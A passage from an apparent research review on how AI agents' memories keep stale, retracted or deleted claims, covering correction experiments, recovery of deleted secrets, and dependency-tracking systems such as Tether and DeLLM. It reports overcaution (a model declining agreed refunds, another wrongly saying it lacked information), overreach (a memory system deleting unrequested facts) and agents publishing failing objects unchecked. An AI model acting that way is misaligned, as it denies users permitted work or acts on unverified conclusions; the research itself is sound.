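The larger models were easier to fool partly because they could read the dates. A difference of one day was enough, and a longer gap added little. An agent could create this difference by accident when it tidies its own memory. If an engineer's correction arrives on Thursday and the agent summarizes its older entries on Friday, the old claim now has a later date than the correction.

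This problem is not specific to memory. When Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong statement as a document instead of a memory, the three smaller models relied on it more, and the largest relied on it about as much. An agent's stale entries are one case of the wider problem of conflicting evidence in a context, which also arises with search results and old emails.

### Explicit corrections

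*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) reports the experiment that most resembles a human retraction study. It uses 200 short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The model then has to continue the sentence "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control version, the first sentence says the *dinner* is on Thursday, so the word "Thursday" appears just as often but the false claim is absent.

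Ding compared the probabilities each model assigned to the old and new days. In eight of nine open models, the odds of the old day against the new one were roughly two to ten times as high after the corrected claim as in the control. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which shifted away from the old day, as if it had learned to avoid values that had been corrected.

These are relative odds, so they don't mean that the models usually gave the wrong day. If the odds of "Thursday" were one in a thousand in the control, a tenfold increase would only bring them to one in a hundred. That would hardly show on a short factual question, but it could matter more over a long task where the agent makes many decisions that involve the claim.

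The experiment also gives a mechanism. A language model of this kind computes an internal state for each word as it reads and never revises that state. A correction changes what the model computes afterwards, but later words can still draw on the states for the old claim. In three of the models, including the largest, Llama-3.1-70B, the answer took the old value at least partly from the original statement. In the other six, the old value came through the text that followed, including the correction. Either way, as Ding points out, adding a correction is a weaker intervention than removing the old text from the context. The human retrieval explanation, in which the claim and the correction both stay in memory and compete, describes this almost literally.

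Explicit corrections often succeed. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), models that had adopted a falsehood returned to the truth in 108 of 115 cases when given a true correction with no supporting evidence. But the experiments did not establish that models can reliably tell true corrections from false ones, so in some of these cases the models may have simply complied.

A model's error is also harder to correct when the reasoning behind it remains in the context. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) gave a model that had answered a question wrongly another chance, with one of three kinds of advice. When the context held only the model's wrong conclusion instead of its full wrong reasoning, the share of cases in which it ended on the right answer rose from 8.5% to 29.6%, from 23.3% to 43.9%, or from 71.4% to 89.7%, depending on the advice. Presenting the wrong reasoning as somebody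 else's also made the model more likely to abandon it, but with the strongest advice this helped less than removing the reasoning. An agent that keeps its reasoning in its records will therefore probably be harder to correct than one that keeps only the result.

*Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) put wrong equations into mathematics problems that an earlier generation of models could otherwise solve. The models had trouble correcting the equations even when explicitly instructed to.

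### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) argue in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that models give up true beliefs more readily than false ones. If so, errors would build up in an agent's memory even if it received as many good corrections as bad ones. In their experiment, four open models answered multiple-choice questions, read the answers of six simulated colleagues, and then answered again.

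When all six colleagues agreed on the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, compared with 15.6% when the colleagues disagreed. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7%. Agreement on a wrong answer therefore had an effect of 47.3 percentage points, and agreement on the right answer had an effect of 18.8.

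Qu et al. mention two other possible reasons for the gap. The colleagues gave answers without reasons, which may be enough to raise a doubt but not to teach a model how to solve a problem. The questions that a model had first got wrong were also probably harder. A third possible reason is the baseline, a group in which three of the six colleagues gave the right answer and the others each gave a different wrong one. Unanimity on the right answer was therefore a smaller change from the baseline than unanimity on a wrong one.

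The average also covers four models that behaved very differently. Qwen2.5-7B accepted almost anything, giving up 95.5% of its correct answers and fixing 98.2% of its wrong ones. Right answers influenced Mistral-7B more than wrong ones did, and Gemma-2-9B hardly changed its answers in either case. The models don't seem to share a general attachment to errors. At least for Qwen2.5-7B, the problem is closer to the opposite, because a model that accepts every correction will also accept the next mistaken one.

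### Claims trained into the weights

Editing the memory store can't remove a claim that training has put into the model's weights. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements, then tested both their answers and the decisions that depended on those answers. One of the two main cases comes from real misinformation about a fire, so it can be compared with the warehouse case.

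During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text. They then asked the copies for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson, which made them somewhat like the inference questions in the human studies.

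The copies trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers. Those trained on corrected posts did so in 3 of 36, and those trained on neutral text in 1. The copies trained on corrected posts had never seen the false ones, so they are more like the students who never read about the paint and gas. The experiment therefore measures how much the claim affects a model's answers when it is left uncorrected, but not how much of that effect would remain after a correction.

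Tian and Rizoiu rewrote the posts to vary the number and the wording separately, and found that models picked up the false claim from the wording. Passages with the phrase "arrests for arson" led models to assert arson arrests in 58.3% of answers even when the number was the correct 24. Models never made that claim when the passages gave the number as 183 but referred to charges. A search of the models' answers for "183" would therefore miss much of the false story, just as a search for "50 MB" would miss the agent's rule about splitting imports.

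In the other main case, a correction does follow the false claim. Tian and Rizoiu taught a model false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then trained it on the true ones. Afterwards it preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. They also had the model play a guessing game, in which it answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cards. The corrected model's answers led to the right card 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A copy that went through the same correction without first learning the false capitals reached 88.4%.

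There was little sign that the model still reasoned from the error, although the result looks like an extreme case of continued influence. Its answers led to the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, and its answers to the yes-or-no questions had become close to random. Training the model on false statements and then correcting it had damaged its ability to use what it knew. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had stood beside the true ones in training instead of replacing them. In that version, the corrected model still picked the right card 82.7% of the time.

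Before any correction, eight models trained on false capitals chose the false one in at least 95.8% of direct comparisons, but the training made them only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more likely to choose it in the guessing game. The models asserted the false claim but mostly failed to use it, whereas the warehouse students tended to deny the retracted claim when asked directly and use it elsewhere.

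### Agents ignore correct entries too

Agents often fail to act on correct memory entries, so stale entries don't persist simply because agents follow whatever is in memory. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) gave agents tasks that depended on facts from earlier sessions, such as paying the refund amount a user had agreed to. In one set of tasks, the user had since changed the fact. Retrieval brought the latest value into the context in 55 of these episodes, and the agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, acted on it in 30. Mishra and Mishra call the remaining share, 0.45, the ignore rate.

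That figure mixes two problems. Retrieval in this test tended to return old and new values together, and the agent sometimes picked the old one, which is the failure Poikarayil and colleagues isolated. A cleaner case is the set of tasks where no facts changed and the agent had a full transcript of the earlier sessions but had to combine several facts. The agent still failed to use everything it needed in up to half of those episodes. Both figures are upper limits, because the automatic check missed some values that the agent had used in a different format.

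Refusing to act on an entry can also be sensible. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of a set of refund tasks when given a full transcript, while three other models had completed all of them. It quoted the agreed amounts correctly but declined to pay them, because the only evidence for them was its own earlier messages confirming what the user had said. Declining would have been right if the amounts had been false. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all the tasks with the full transcript and 75% when it relied on retrieval. It completed all of them with a store that overwrote old values, so removing the conflict beforehand still helped.

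Robots in simulated homes make the opposite error. In *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined 400 failures and found that 61.3% began when the model acted on a memory that its own history contradicted, for example by going back to the bed for a book it had since seen on the desk. Because the sample contains only failures, it doesn't show how often a model with an outdated memory goes wrong.

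The ignore rate also matters for measuring retraction. Suppose an agent acts on a claim 55% of the time while the claim stands, 30% of the time after a retraction, and never if it hasn't seen the claim. More than half of the claim's influence has survived the retraction, because 30 is more than half of 55. Someone who looked only at the 30% might conclude that the retraction had mostly worked.

### How much influence survives

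To calculate surviving influence, we need to know how much an agent relies on a claim before it is retracted (U), after it is retracted (R), and when the agent has never seen it (N). STALE measures only R. Poikarayil and colleagues measured R and N but not U. If their models would always have repeated the outdated fact when they saw it without the correction, the surviving influence is about 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.12 for Qwen3-14B. Ding's meeting-day experiment also lacks U.

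All three rates can be assembled from another part of Hu and Ramachandran's study, in which only memory held the answer. The four models chose the outdated value 92% to 100% of the time when memory held only that value, and went wrong at most 6% of the time when it held only the right one. When memory held both, the two smaller models chose the outdated value half the time and the two larger ones almost never. The surviving influence is therefore about 0.5 for the smaller models and about 0 for the larger ones. However, guessing between the two values would also produce 0.5, and the zero depends on the cues, since a later date on the note brought the outdated value back in the calendar test.

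Ding reports a similar ratio directly, but for grammar. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted and then has to drop that reading. Across 22 models, the abandoned reading still affected how the models treated later sentences, and the effect was 76% as strong as that of a sentence in which the man did hunt the deer. The controls are good, but a misread sentence is very different from a false belief about a database.

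The largest gap is that most of these tests use questions that call for the disputed fact itself, or for an action that simply repeats it, whereas the warehouse experiments relied on indirect questions. STALE's planning questions come closest, but they involve no explicit retraction and no control group. A proper test using the import limit would give one agent the false entry, another the entry and the engineer's correction, and a third only the news that a credential had expired. The researcher would then ask each agent to plan a large data transfer, without mentioning file sizes, and count how often the plan split the files.

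## Why does deleting an entry leave its content behind?

Deleting an entry from a working agent's memory removes one item from the store, but retrieval can still return other entries with the same content. Deleting a claim seems safer than keeping it beside its correction, because a model that reads both may follow either one. In Vinayaka's test, leaving outdated facts out of the context raised accuracy by about 20 points, but the test controlled everything the model read, which deleting a single entry does not do.

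Most research on this problem concerns privacy. Researchers give an agent a secret, delete it, and try to get it back. Secrets suit these experiments because an agent that has never seen a five-digit code is very unlikely to guess it.

### How one sentence spreads

Ameur and colleagues give the example of a user, Alice, who tells her assistant a new door code, 74200. By the end of the day, the assistant has stored the code twice more, in a summary of her messages and as a separate fact about her. A week later, it uses the summary to write a profile of her. If Alice then deletes her message, the code may remain in the summary, the separate fact and the profile.

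Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets like this one in the 2,795 turns of conversation that produced 967 derived entries. The 1.5-billion-parameter model copied 14 of the secrets exactly into at least one derived entry. A 7-billion-parameter model working on a larger set of conversations copied 60 of 71. Better models may therefore leave more copies, since a good summary keeps specific details.

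The agent's own replies also preserve information from earlier messages. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) shows a conversation that begins with the user saying they live in Paris. After the two messages that mention this are deleted, a reader can still work out the city from two later replies. A short context doesn't prevent the problem. In another example, the model sees only the last five messages, so it can't see the user's first message when it writes the eighth. The eighth still reflects the user's location because the model can see the fourth, which it wrote when the first was still visible.

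Storage software keeps further copies of an entry. A database may leave deleted rows in unused parts of its file. Memory systems also store each entry as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that they can search entries by similarity. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) explains that the most common type of vector index only marks a vector as deleted and leaves the index file unchanged. Software can turn such a vector back into text with roughly the original meaning.

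When Mem0 version 2.2.1 deletes a memory, it copies the old text into a history table. Ameur and colleagues sent it six messages containing three secrets, then searched for the secrets and deleted every matching memory. No remaining memory mentioned the secrets, but all three were still in Mem0's files.

Content left in a history table or an unused part of a file is a serious risk if someone steals the disk, but the agent can't act on it because it never enters the agent's context. A backup could affect the agent if an engineer restored it. Summaries, extracted facts and old replies are the more immediate problem, because ordinary retrieval can return them.

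### Recovering a deleted secret with one question

AfterDeleteBench, a benchmark by Saleh and colleagues, runs each history with and without a secret to measure how much an agent can still reveal after deletion. In the main test, the memory contained a user's messages and a summary made by joining their text together. The testers deleted the message containing a secret code but left the summary, then asked Qwen2.5-7B for the code.

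When asked one question, the agents produced the exact code for 68% of 200 invented users and for 64% of another 200 whose histories followed different templates. Matched agents that had never seen the code produced it in none of the 400 cases.

The benchmark does not measure U, the rate with the message still in place, but these figures set a minimum for the surviving influence, r. Because the control rate N is 0 and U is at most 1, r is at least 0.68 for the first group and 0.64 for the second. The test measured influence only on the agent's ability to state the code.

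Unsurprisingly, the model could still recover the code after the message was deleted, because the summary held the code word for word and the model read the whole memory. When the memory held only separate messages and no summary, deleting the message brought recovery to zero.

A second test is more informative because no complete copy of the code remained in memory. Each code consisted of a region, a word and a number, which the memory stored separately, and the format for joining them was public. Across three small open models, a single question recovered the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. When the testers left out the number, no model produced a full code, but the models still gave the region and the word in most cases. With or without the number, a search of the memory for the full code would have found nothing.

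In the main test, the model recovered none of the secret codes that were spread across several records. These codes belonged to 50 users in each group, and their records lacked the clear labels and format of the second test. Separate pieces seem most dangerous when the agent also has information about how they fit together.

Saleh and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to discard every summary that had used the deleted message and rebuild it from the remaining messages. This reduced recovery to zero, but it required a complete record of which messages had gone into each summary, which a real system may not have. The second was a filter that blocked attempts to write the exact code back into memory. It did not change recovery, because the code was still in the summary.

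The study also shows that a test can easily miss a failed deletion. In one version, the instructions were to put the code in one part of the reply, but the scoring program checked another. Two models scored zero, although about three quarters of their replies in one group contained the code.

### Facts that follow from other records

An agent may also work out a deleted fact from records that don't mention it. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem, with 456 secrets in fifteen long fictional conversations. Each secret has at least one message that states it outright and about eight others that support it without stating it.

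In one case, a user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the chief financial officer's wife. Other messages reveal that the company hired the firm, who owns it, whom the owner is married to, and what job the owner's spouse has. Anyone who can read all of these messages can still work out the secret.

Zhang and colleagues first deleted the messages that stated the secret, along with everything derived from them. They then deleted ten more messages, either the ten that the system's own search ranked as most relevant to the request or ten that a language model picked from the top twenty. Ten deletions should have been enough, because breaking every route to a secret took three well-chosen deletions on average and never more than five.

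They also measured recovery in two ways. They asked the system a multiple-choice question, which it answered using its own retrieval, and they gave the same model all the surviving evidence directly. Given this evidence, and depending on the memory system and the model, the model recovered 85% to 99% of secrets after the first deletion, 48% to 86% after the search-ranked cleanup, and 39% to 76% after the model-guided cleanup.

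The table shows how this varied by kind of fact. The figures are average percentages for four of the five memory systems, each tested with four models.

| How the evidence supports the secret | Recovered from surviving evidence, statement deleted | Recovered from surviving evidence, after model-guided cleanup | Recovered through the system's own retrieval, after the same cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
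| Several details about one person or thing | 99 | 60 | 31 |
| A chain linking different people or firms | 96 | 72 | 9 |
| A total or pattern across records | 82 | 24 | 8 |
| The order of events | 99 | 58 | 28 |

Chains were the hardest to remove, although they needed the fewest deletions. Their evidence names the people and firms in the request but shares few other words with it, so a similarity search ranks it low. This low ranking also makes chains look forgotten. Using their own retrieval, the systems answered 81% of questions about chains correctly before any deletion and 18% after the statement was deleted, even though almost all the secrets could still be recovered from the evidence. Totals were easier to remove because the search found more of their evidence and losing one value can make a total unrecoverable.

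The main difficulty was finding the evidence. The top twenty search results contained only about half of it. In tests on a subset of the secrets, deleting all twenty instead of ten reduced recovery by at most 6.5 percentage points. Choosing ten from a list of sixty reduced it by 12.5 to 23.9 points. In the cases Zhang and colleagues counted, nearly two thirds of the messages the model chose to delete were not evidence for the secret.

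### When the user asks the agent to forget

Users often just tell an agent to forget something. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems, and models that kept the whole dialogue in context, on 135 such requests in 50 long dialogues. Some requests covered a single fact, and others covered a whole category, a period of time, or a conclusion the agent could draw from other facts. In a control version of each dialogue, small talk replaced the requests. A system earned credit for forgetting a fact only if it could recall that fact in the control version.

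To pass a request, a system generally had to stop revealing the information, even when probed with five kinds of question. It also had to answer questions about unrelated facts and learn new facts of the same kind. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none.

Many systems failed at even the simplest part of this strict standard. A basic retrieval system has no way to delete anything, so it stores a deletion request as one more message. SimpleMem turns each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. Mem0 can delete memories but seldom did. When it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, it passed the forgetting test on only 8.5% of questions.

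Some systems deleted or withheld too much. LangMem reached 37.9% on the forgetting test with the same model, but it also deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 53.6% with the full dialogue in context, partly by refusing to answer too often. In 66 of its 81 failures on unrelated facts, it responded that it didn't have the information.

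Requests to replace a fact are the closest to correcting a false claim. In one, a user who used to like Thai, Mexican and vegetarian restaurants asks the agent to remember only Italian ones. With GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but no system resisted more than 30.5% of the attempts to extract the old one. Revealing the old value is a failure if it is a secret. If it is merely wrong, an agent can reveal it without error as long as it treats it as outdated, and the scores do not separate that agent from one that still treats the old value as current.

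Ohrimenko obtained similar results with two small OpenAI models that kept their conversations in context. Each model received ten statements about each of 100 invented people and then a request to remove one of them. Accuracy on the removed facts fell only from 100% to 96% for one model and to 98.5% for the other. In a second test with longer facts, GPT-5-nano's accuracy rose from 89% to 95% after the deletion requests. Ohrimenko suggests that this happened because the requests repeated the facts, placing them closer to the questions in the context.

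### Deleting everything that came from it

Ohrimenko's remedy, a system called DeLLM, records which messages were in the model's context when it generated each reply. If a user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes every reply generated with that message in context, then every reply generated with those replies in context, and so on.

This reduced accuracy on the deleted facts to 2.5%, close to the 1% to 1.7% scored by models with no memory, while accuracy on the other facts stayed at 100%. In a test on 20 of the invented people, deleting messages by their similarity to the request matched DeLLM only with a setting so broad that accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8%.

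In an ordinary chat, each reply draws on the one before it, so with this method deleting one message would delete everything after it. DeLLM avoids this by showing the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for relevance. This lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points on one set of conversations but improved it on another. DeLLM also doesn't track links between a user's own messages, so deleting "I live in Paris" doesn't delete a separate remark about running beside the Seine.

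Ameur and colleagues apply the same principle with encryption. Their system, LinEra, encrypts each entry with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model saw while writing it. Destroying the key to Alice's message makes the fact, the summary and the profile unreadable, even in backups, without anyone having to find them first. An attacker with every file and all the current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each entry had its own unrelated key, and none with LinEra.

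Each deletion can take many harmless entries with it. Suppose a derived entry depends on f messages, and a user deletes a random fraction p of all messages. The chance that the entry survives is then

(1 − p)^f.

If the user deletes 1% of messages, an entry that depends on 4 of them has a 96% chance of surviving, while one that depends on 200 has a 13% chance. In the larger experiment, the model could see earlier summaries when it wrote new session summaries, so derived entries depended on about 180 messages on average. Deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived entries. When the model wrote its entries from four messages at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%.

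Much of the answer quality lost through deletion can be recovered. For the memory built from session summaries, deleting 1% of the messages cut an answer-quality score from 27.8 to 13.8, but the score returned to 27.9 after the model rewrote the affected sessions from the surviving messages. However, LinEra cannot remove a fact that also came from elsewhere. If Alice mentioned her code in two messages and deletes one, the code remains in the other.

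### From secrets to false claims

In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that suppressing an answer, deleting a record and stopping the record from influencing later actions are different outcomes, and each needs its own evidence. The tests of secrets mostly measure whether a model can produce a deleted fact when asked. An agent might be able to do that and still never use the fact in its work. Zhang and colleagues also got their higher recovery figures by giving the model evidence that its own search often missed. Such evidence is a risk for as long as it exists if it reveals a secret, but if it supports a false claim, it does no harm until something retrieves it.

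In another respect, the tests may underestimate the problem. An entry can carry the influence of a false claim without repeating any of it, as the rule "always split imports" does. A test that searches for the deleted text would count such an entry as clean.

A model that summarises a conversation probably copies false claims in much the same way as true ones, because there is no particular reason for it to treat them differently. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that harmful entries can also leave traces in summaries, indexes and copies, so that contamination returns after a cleanup that seemed to succeed.

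Deleting the supporting evidence along with the entry makes sense for a secret but can be a mistake for a false claim. The agent inferred the import limit from accurate records of two imports. If an engineer deletes only the entry about the limit, the agent could draw the same conclusion from those records again. Deleting the records too would prevent this, but it would also remove accurate history. It would be better to keep them and add that the credential had expired.

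*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that deleted information still affects what an agent does. Deleting the stored record while leaving the agent's working state in place made no difference, because the information remained in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cached computations. In one set of tool-use tasks, 98% of the leaks appeared in the routing arguments of tool calls, where the deleted information could influence the agent's actions without anyone asking about it.

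## Why do conclusions outlive the premises they rested on?

Conclusions that an agent drew from a false entry can remain after the entry and every copy of it are gone. The same can happen when a premise was true at first but later stopped being true, as with the software library and the revoked signing key.

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* gives the full history of that case. In the first session, a user pastes a list showing that the library, grouse v2, uses a model, aspen v3, which is signed with a key, onyx v4. The agent checks all three and stores passing verdicts. In session 23, the user mentions the advisory that revokes onyx v4, and in session 29 the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2. Retrieval returns the entry recording that the library passed, but nothing about the key. The agent publishes the library, along with two other objects whose support had failed, without running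 any checks.

People report that a premise has failed, but the failure also affects conclusions that may be several steps of reasoning away. Wang and colleagues call this the non-locality of invalidation. A system that looks for contradictions tends to miss these effects, because a revoked key does not contradict a verdict about a library. STALE's propagated conflicts, such as the broken leg and the cycle commute, have the same structure, but the plain models in that test had both statements in their context. An agent that retrieves ten entries at a time may never retrieve both together.

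### Why a more capable model can't tell

Two memory stores could be identical except that only one records the revocation of the key onyx v4. When a user asks the agent to publish the library grouse v2, retrieval returns the same ten entries from both stores, none of them about the key. The model reads the same text, so it makes the same decision, or has the same chance of making each decision if its answers vary. Publishing is wrong if the key was revoked, and holding the library back is wrong if it wasn't, though that only delays the release. To be right in both cases, the agent has to check the library again, which is the work that memory was supposed to save.

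The argument holds however capable the model is. A cautious model could decide to distrust all old verdicts, but then it would also re-check the sound ones. A larger context doesn't solve the problem either, because a longer chain or a store with more entries can again leave the revocation outside the context. The argument does assume that retrieval returns entries exactly as the agent stored them. A memory system can therefore avoid the problem by retrieving a verdict together with the entries it rests on, or by changing the verdict's text when its support has failed.

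### How often agents publish a void verdict

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, Fallout, to measure the problem. It generates simulated histories in which software, research data or manufactured parts depend on one another. An object v passes only if nothing is wrong with v itself and everything it rests on also passes:

pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ … ∧ pass(uₙ)

Here own(v) is the object's own condition, and u₁ to uₙ are the objects directly beneath it. A simulated user, who does not know what the experiment tests, tells the agent about the dependencies through pasted documents and about most of the failures through advisories or passing remarks. The agent can call a verification tool that reports whether an object passes, but never why. The agent's instructions are to reuse what is already established in memory, check only what is still open, and never publish a failing object.

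The main test had 720 requests covering 2,903 objects, and OpenAI's GPT-6-luna both wrote the memory and acted on it. The table gives the percentage of failing objects that the agent published, by how far away the failure was, and the average number of checks per object.

| Memory | Object itself failed | Failure 1 link away | 2 links away | 3 or more links away | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
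| None, so the agent checks everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Plain facts | 1.2 | 55.2 | 61.5 | 70.8 | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 16.7 | 40.2 | 39.2 | 48.3 | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 0.8 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 12.8 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 6.7 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 0.83 |
| Tether | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.63 |

When its memory stored plain facts, the agent published 62% of the objects whose failure was upstream (844 of 1,364). It rarely published an object that had itself failed, because the notice then named that object and the model corrected its verdict.

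Much of this fits the argument about identical contexts. When the agent relied on an outdated verdict and had retrieved nothing about the failed premise, it published 645 of 657 objects. When an entry about the failed premise was in its context, it still published 199 of 318. Even when the model could see the whole store, both while writing entries and while acting on them, it published 25%. Evidently, a model that can see all the relevant entries won't always connect them.

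A-Mem, which links related notes, and Graphiti look much safer, but mainly because the agent did not rely on them and re-checked more than four in five objects. In a related test that instructed the agent to rely on memory, it published 37% of the upstream failures with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti. The wording of the instructions also matters a good deal for plain facts. On a smaller, software-only set, the rate was 40.5% with no rule about memory and 89.5% when the agent had to trust any passing verdict.

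### Writing down what a verdict rests on

When an agent reaches a verdict, it can usually see what the verdict depends on, but it may learn of a failure long after it has forgotten those details. Tether, the memory system that Wang and colleagues propose, therefore records the dependencies when the agent reaches the verdict. It stores the same entries as the plain-fact memory, plus a field on each verdict that lists the exact versions it depends on.

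In the signing-key history, the model that writes the memory links grouse v2 to aspen v3 and aspen v3 to onyx v4 in the first session. In session 23, it marks the verdict on onyx v4 as failed, which requires no information about grouse. In session 29, before the agent reads the verdict on grouse v2, a short program follows the links through the whole store, finds the failed key, and changes that verdict from "passed" to "not established". Because memory doesn't settle the question, the agent runs the check and holds the library back.

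With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the objects whose failure was upstream (4 of 1,364) and made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checks everything. It re-checked nearly every affected object but averaged only 0.15 checks per unaffected one. Following the links requires no model call and takes about 0.07 milliseconds per request.

The agent never sees the links. When Wang and colleagues instead showed it the entries upstream of each verdict, it published 2.6% of the failing objects and had to read 55% more text. This also suggests that models are less reliable than a simple program at following a chain.

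Tether also recomputes its withdrawals each time instead of saving them. In a version that saved them, the model maintaining the memory later found "not established" verdicts that had not been stated in any session. It changed 53 of them back to "passed", and the rate of unsafe publication rose to 2.0%. Saved withdrawals are derived entries too, and the model can misread them like any others.

A cruder method discards every verdict older than the latest failure. It was as safe as Tether for upstream failures but required 32% more checks, and if failures kept arriving, it would come close to checking everything.

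*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the work a reset can waste. One project may have a finished implementation, a second an audit receipt, and a third needs both before it can release a product. A notice then voids the receipt. If the agent withdraws only the receipt and the planned release, its plan is correct. If it resets the first two projects, it also avoids the faulty release, but in half the cases it repeats an implementation that was already finished.

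### Truth maintenance

The idea behind Tether is nearly fifty years old. According to *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990), Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at MIT described a separate module, the truth maintenance system, that managed a problem-solving program's beliefs. Doyle published the design in 1979. The module records the inference behind each belief as a "reason" or "justification". In a later summary, Doyle explained that these records let a system trace the consequences of an initial change. A belief is "in" as long as at least one of its justifications holds, and otherwise it is "out".

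According to Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption Based TMS* (1986), truth maintenance systems save a program from repeating inferences and let it draw default conclusions of the form "infer A unless there is evidence to the contrary". De Kleer's version also stores the sets of assumptions under which each conclusion holds, so a program can compare what follows from different assumptions without relabeling all its beliefs each time.

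The agent in the import example made a default inference of this kind. It blamed the file's size because it knew of no other cause. Had it recorded its reasons in Doyle's way, the store would look like this:

| Entry | Recorded reason | After the engineer's finding |
|---|---|---|
| An 80 MB import failed | Tool output | In |
| A 48 MB import succeeded | Tool output | In |
| The database rejects imports over 50 MB | Both imports, unless another cause of the failure is known | Out |
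| The project summary's line about the limit | The limit | Out |
| Always split imports | The limit, with a few successful imports | Out |
| Thirty logs of successful split imports | Tool outputs | In |

The engineer adds one entry, that an expired credential caused the failure. Because the failure now has another cause, the reason for the limit no longer holds and the limit goes out. The program then looks for entries that list the limit among their reasons and finds both the line in the summary and the rule, which a text search would miss. Neither entry has another justification, so both go out too. The logs stay in, because whether a file loaded does not depend on why the agent split it.

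Suppose the agent had also read a manual that recommends splitting large files. The rule would then have a second justification and stay in. In de Kleer's version, the rule would have two sets of assumptions, one containing "nothing else caused the failure" and the other "the manual is right". The engineer's finding would rule out only the first set.

This is harder in a real agent for two reasons. The store would need to hold the summary as separate sentences, as Tether does with its entries, because withdrawing the whole summary would lose everything else in it. Someone or something also has to recognise that an expired credential is "another cause of the failure". The agent in the original story recorded neither its reasons nor its default, only one unqualified sentence about a 50 MB limit.

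Doyle's programs drew their conclusions by explicit steps, so they could log the justification as they went. Later theory doesn't give agents a way to do the same. Almeida and Casals (2026) survey the field's move to the AGM framework, a set of principles for rational changes of belief, in *From Doyle to AGM*. They point out that the framework gives little guidance on data structures or algorithms, and that applying it exactly is computationally intractable in the worst case.

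Once the links exist, following them is easy. In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a model turn each statement in a conversation into updates to a map of which claims depend on which. When a premise is retracted, a program finds every claim with a recorded path to it, in under a microsecond for a conversation of 2,000 turns. They prove that the program flags exactly those claims, but the proof covers only recorded links, so the program can miss a dependent claim if the model leaves out a link.

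### Who supplies the links?

Several other systems from 2026 repair the conclusions that depend on a changed entry. Their main results are hard to compare because the systems get the links between entries and conclusions from different sources.

In the easiest case, an annotator supplies the correct links between memory entries. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 100 short cases. When an entry changes, the system marks it as superseded, marks any entry it supported as needing verification, and marks decisions based on those supported entries as usable only for history. Everything else remains active. The system answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative.

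The links probably mattered much less than a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question. Accuracy fell to 83% without that check, while removing the step that follows the links raised errors only from 3 to 11, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each case had just six old entries and the model could read five items at once, so it nearly always received the new evidence even without that step.

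A protocol can also supply the links, by requiring every stored item to declare what the agent used to produce it. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, assume a complete set of such declarations. When a source changes, their system first takes everything derived from it out of service. It then tries to rebuild the items and returns only those that pass validation. Some repairs need others first, so the system chooses which to attempt by maximising

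Σᵢ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ, with xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever repair i needs repair j.

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system attempts repair i and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the repair's value, cᵢ is its cost, and λ is the weight given to cost.

Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items in service after a change, and MemoRepair left none. The zero follows from the assumption of complete links, which lets the system find and withdraw every dependent item. Rebuilding was less successful, restoring only 5.1% to 45.1% of the repairable items, depending on the benchmark and the kind of change. Attempting every possible repair restored only slightly more, so most of the shortfall came from items that could not be rebuilt or failed validation.

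*TRACE* combines recorded links with a model's judgment to help an agent that leaves a team and returns after its colleagues have changed the plan. The system first applies any recorded replacements, revocations and expiry dates. A model then searches for other changes that might undermine what the agent remembers, and a second step judges each suspected case. On STALE's propagated conflicts, this gave 52.3% accuracy with a Qwen model, against 30.0% for the best of the methods that used fewer tokens. TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens as those methods. Without the search for unrecorded links, accuracy fell by 25.8 points.

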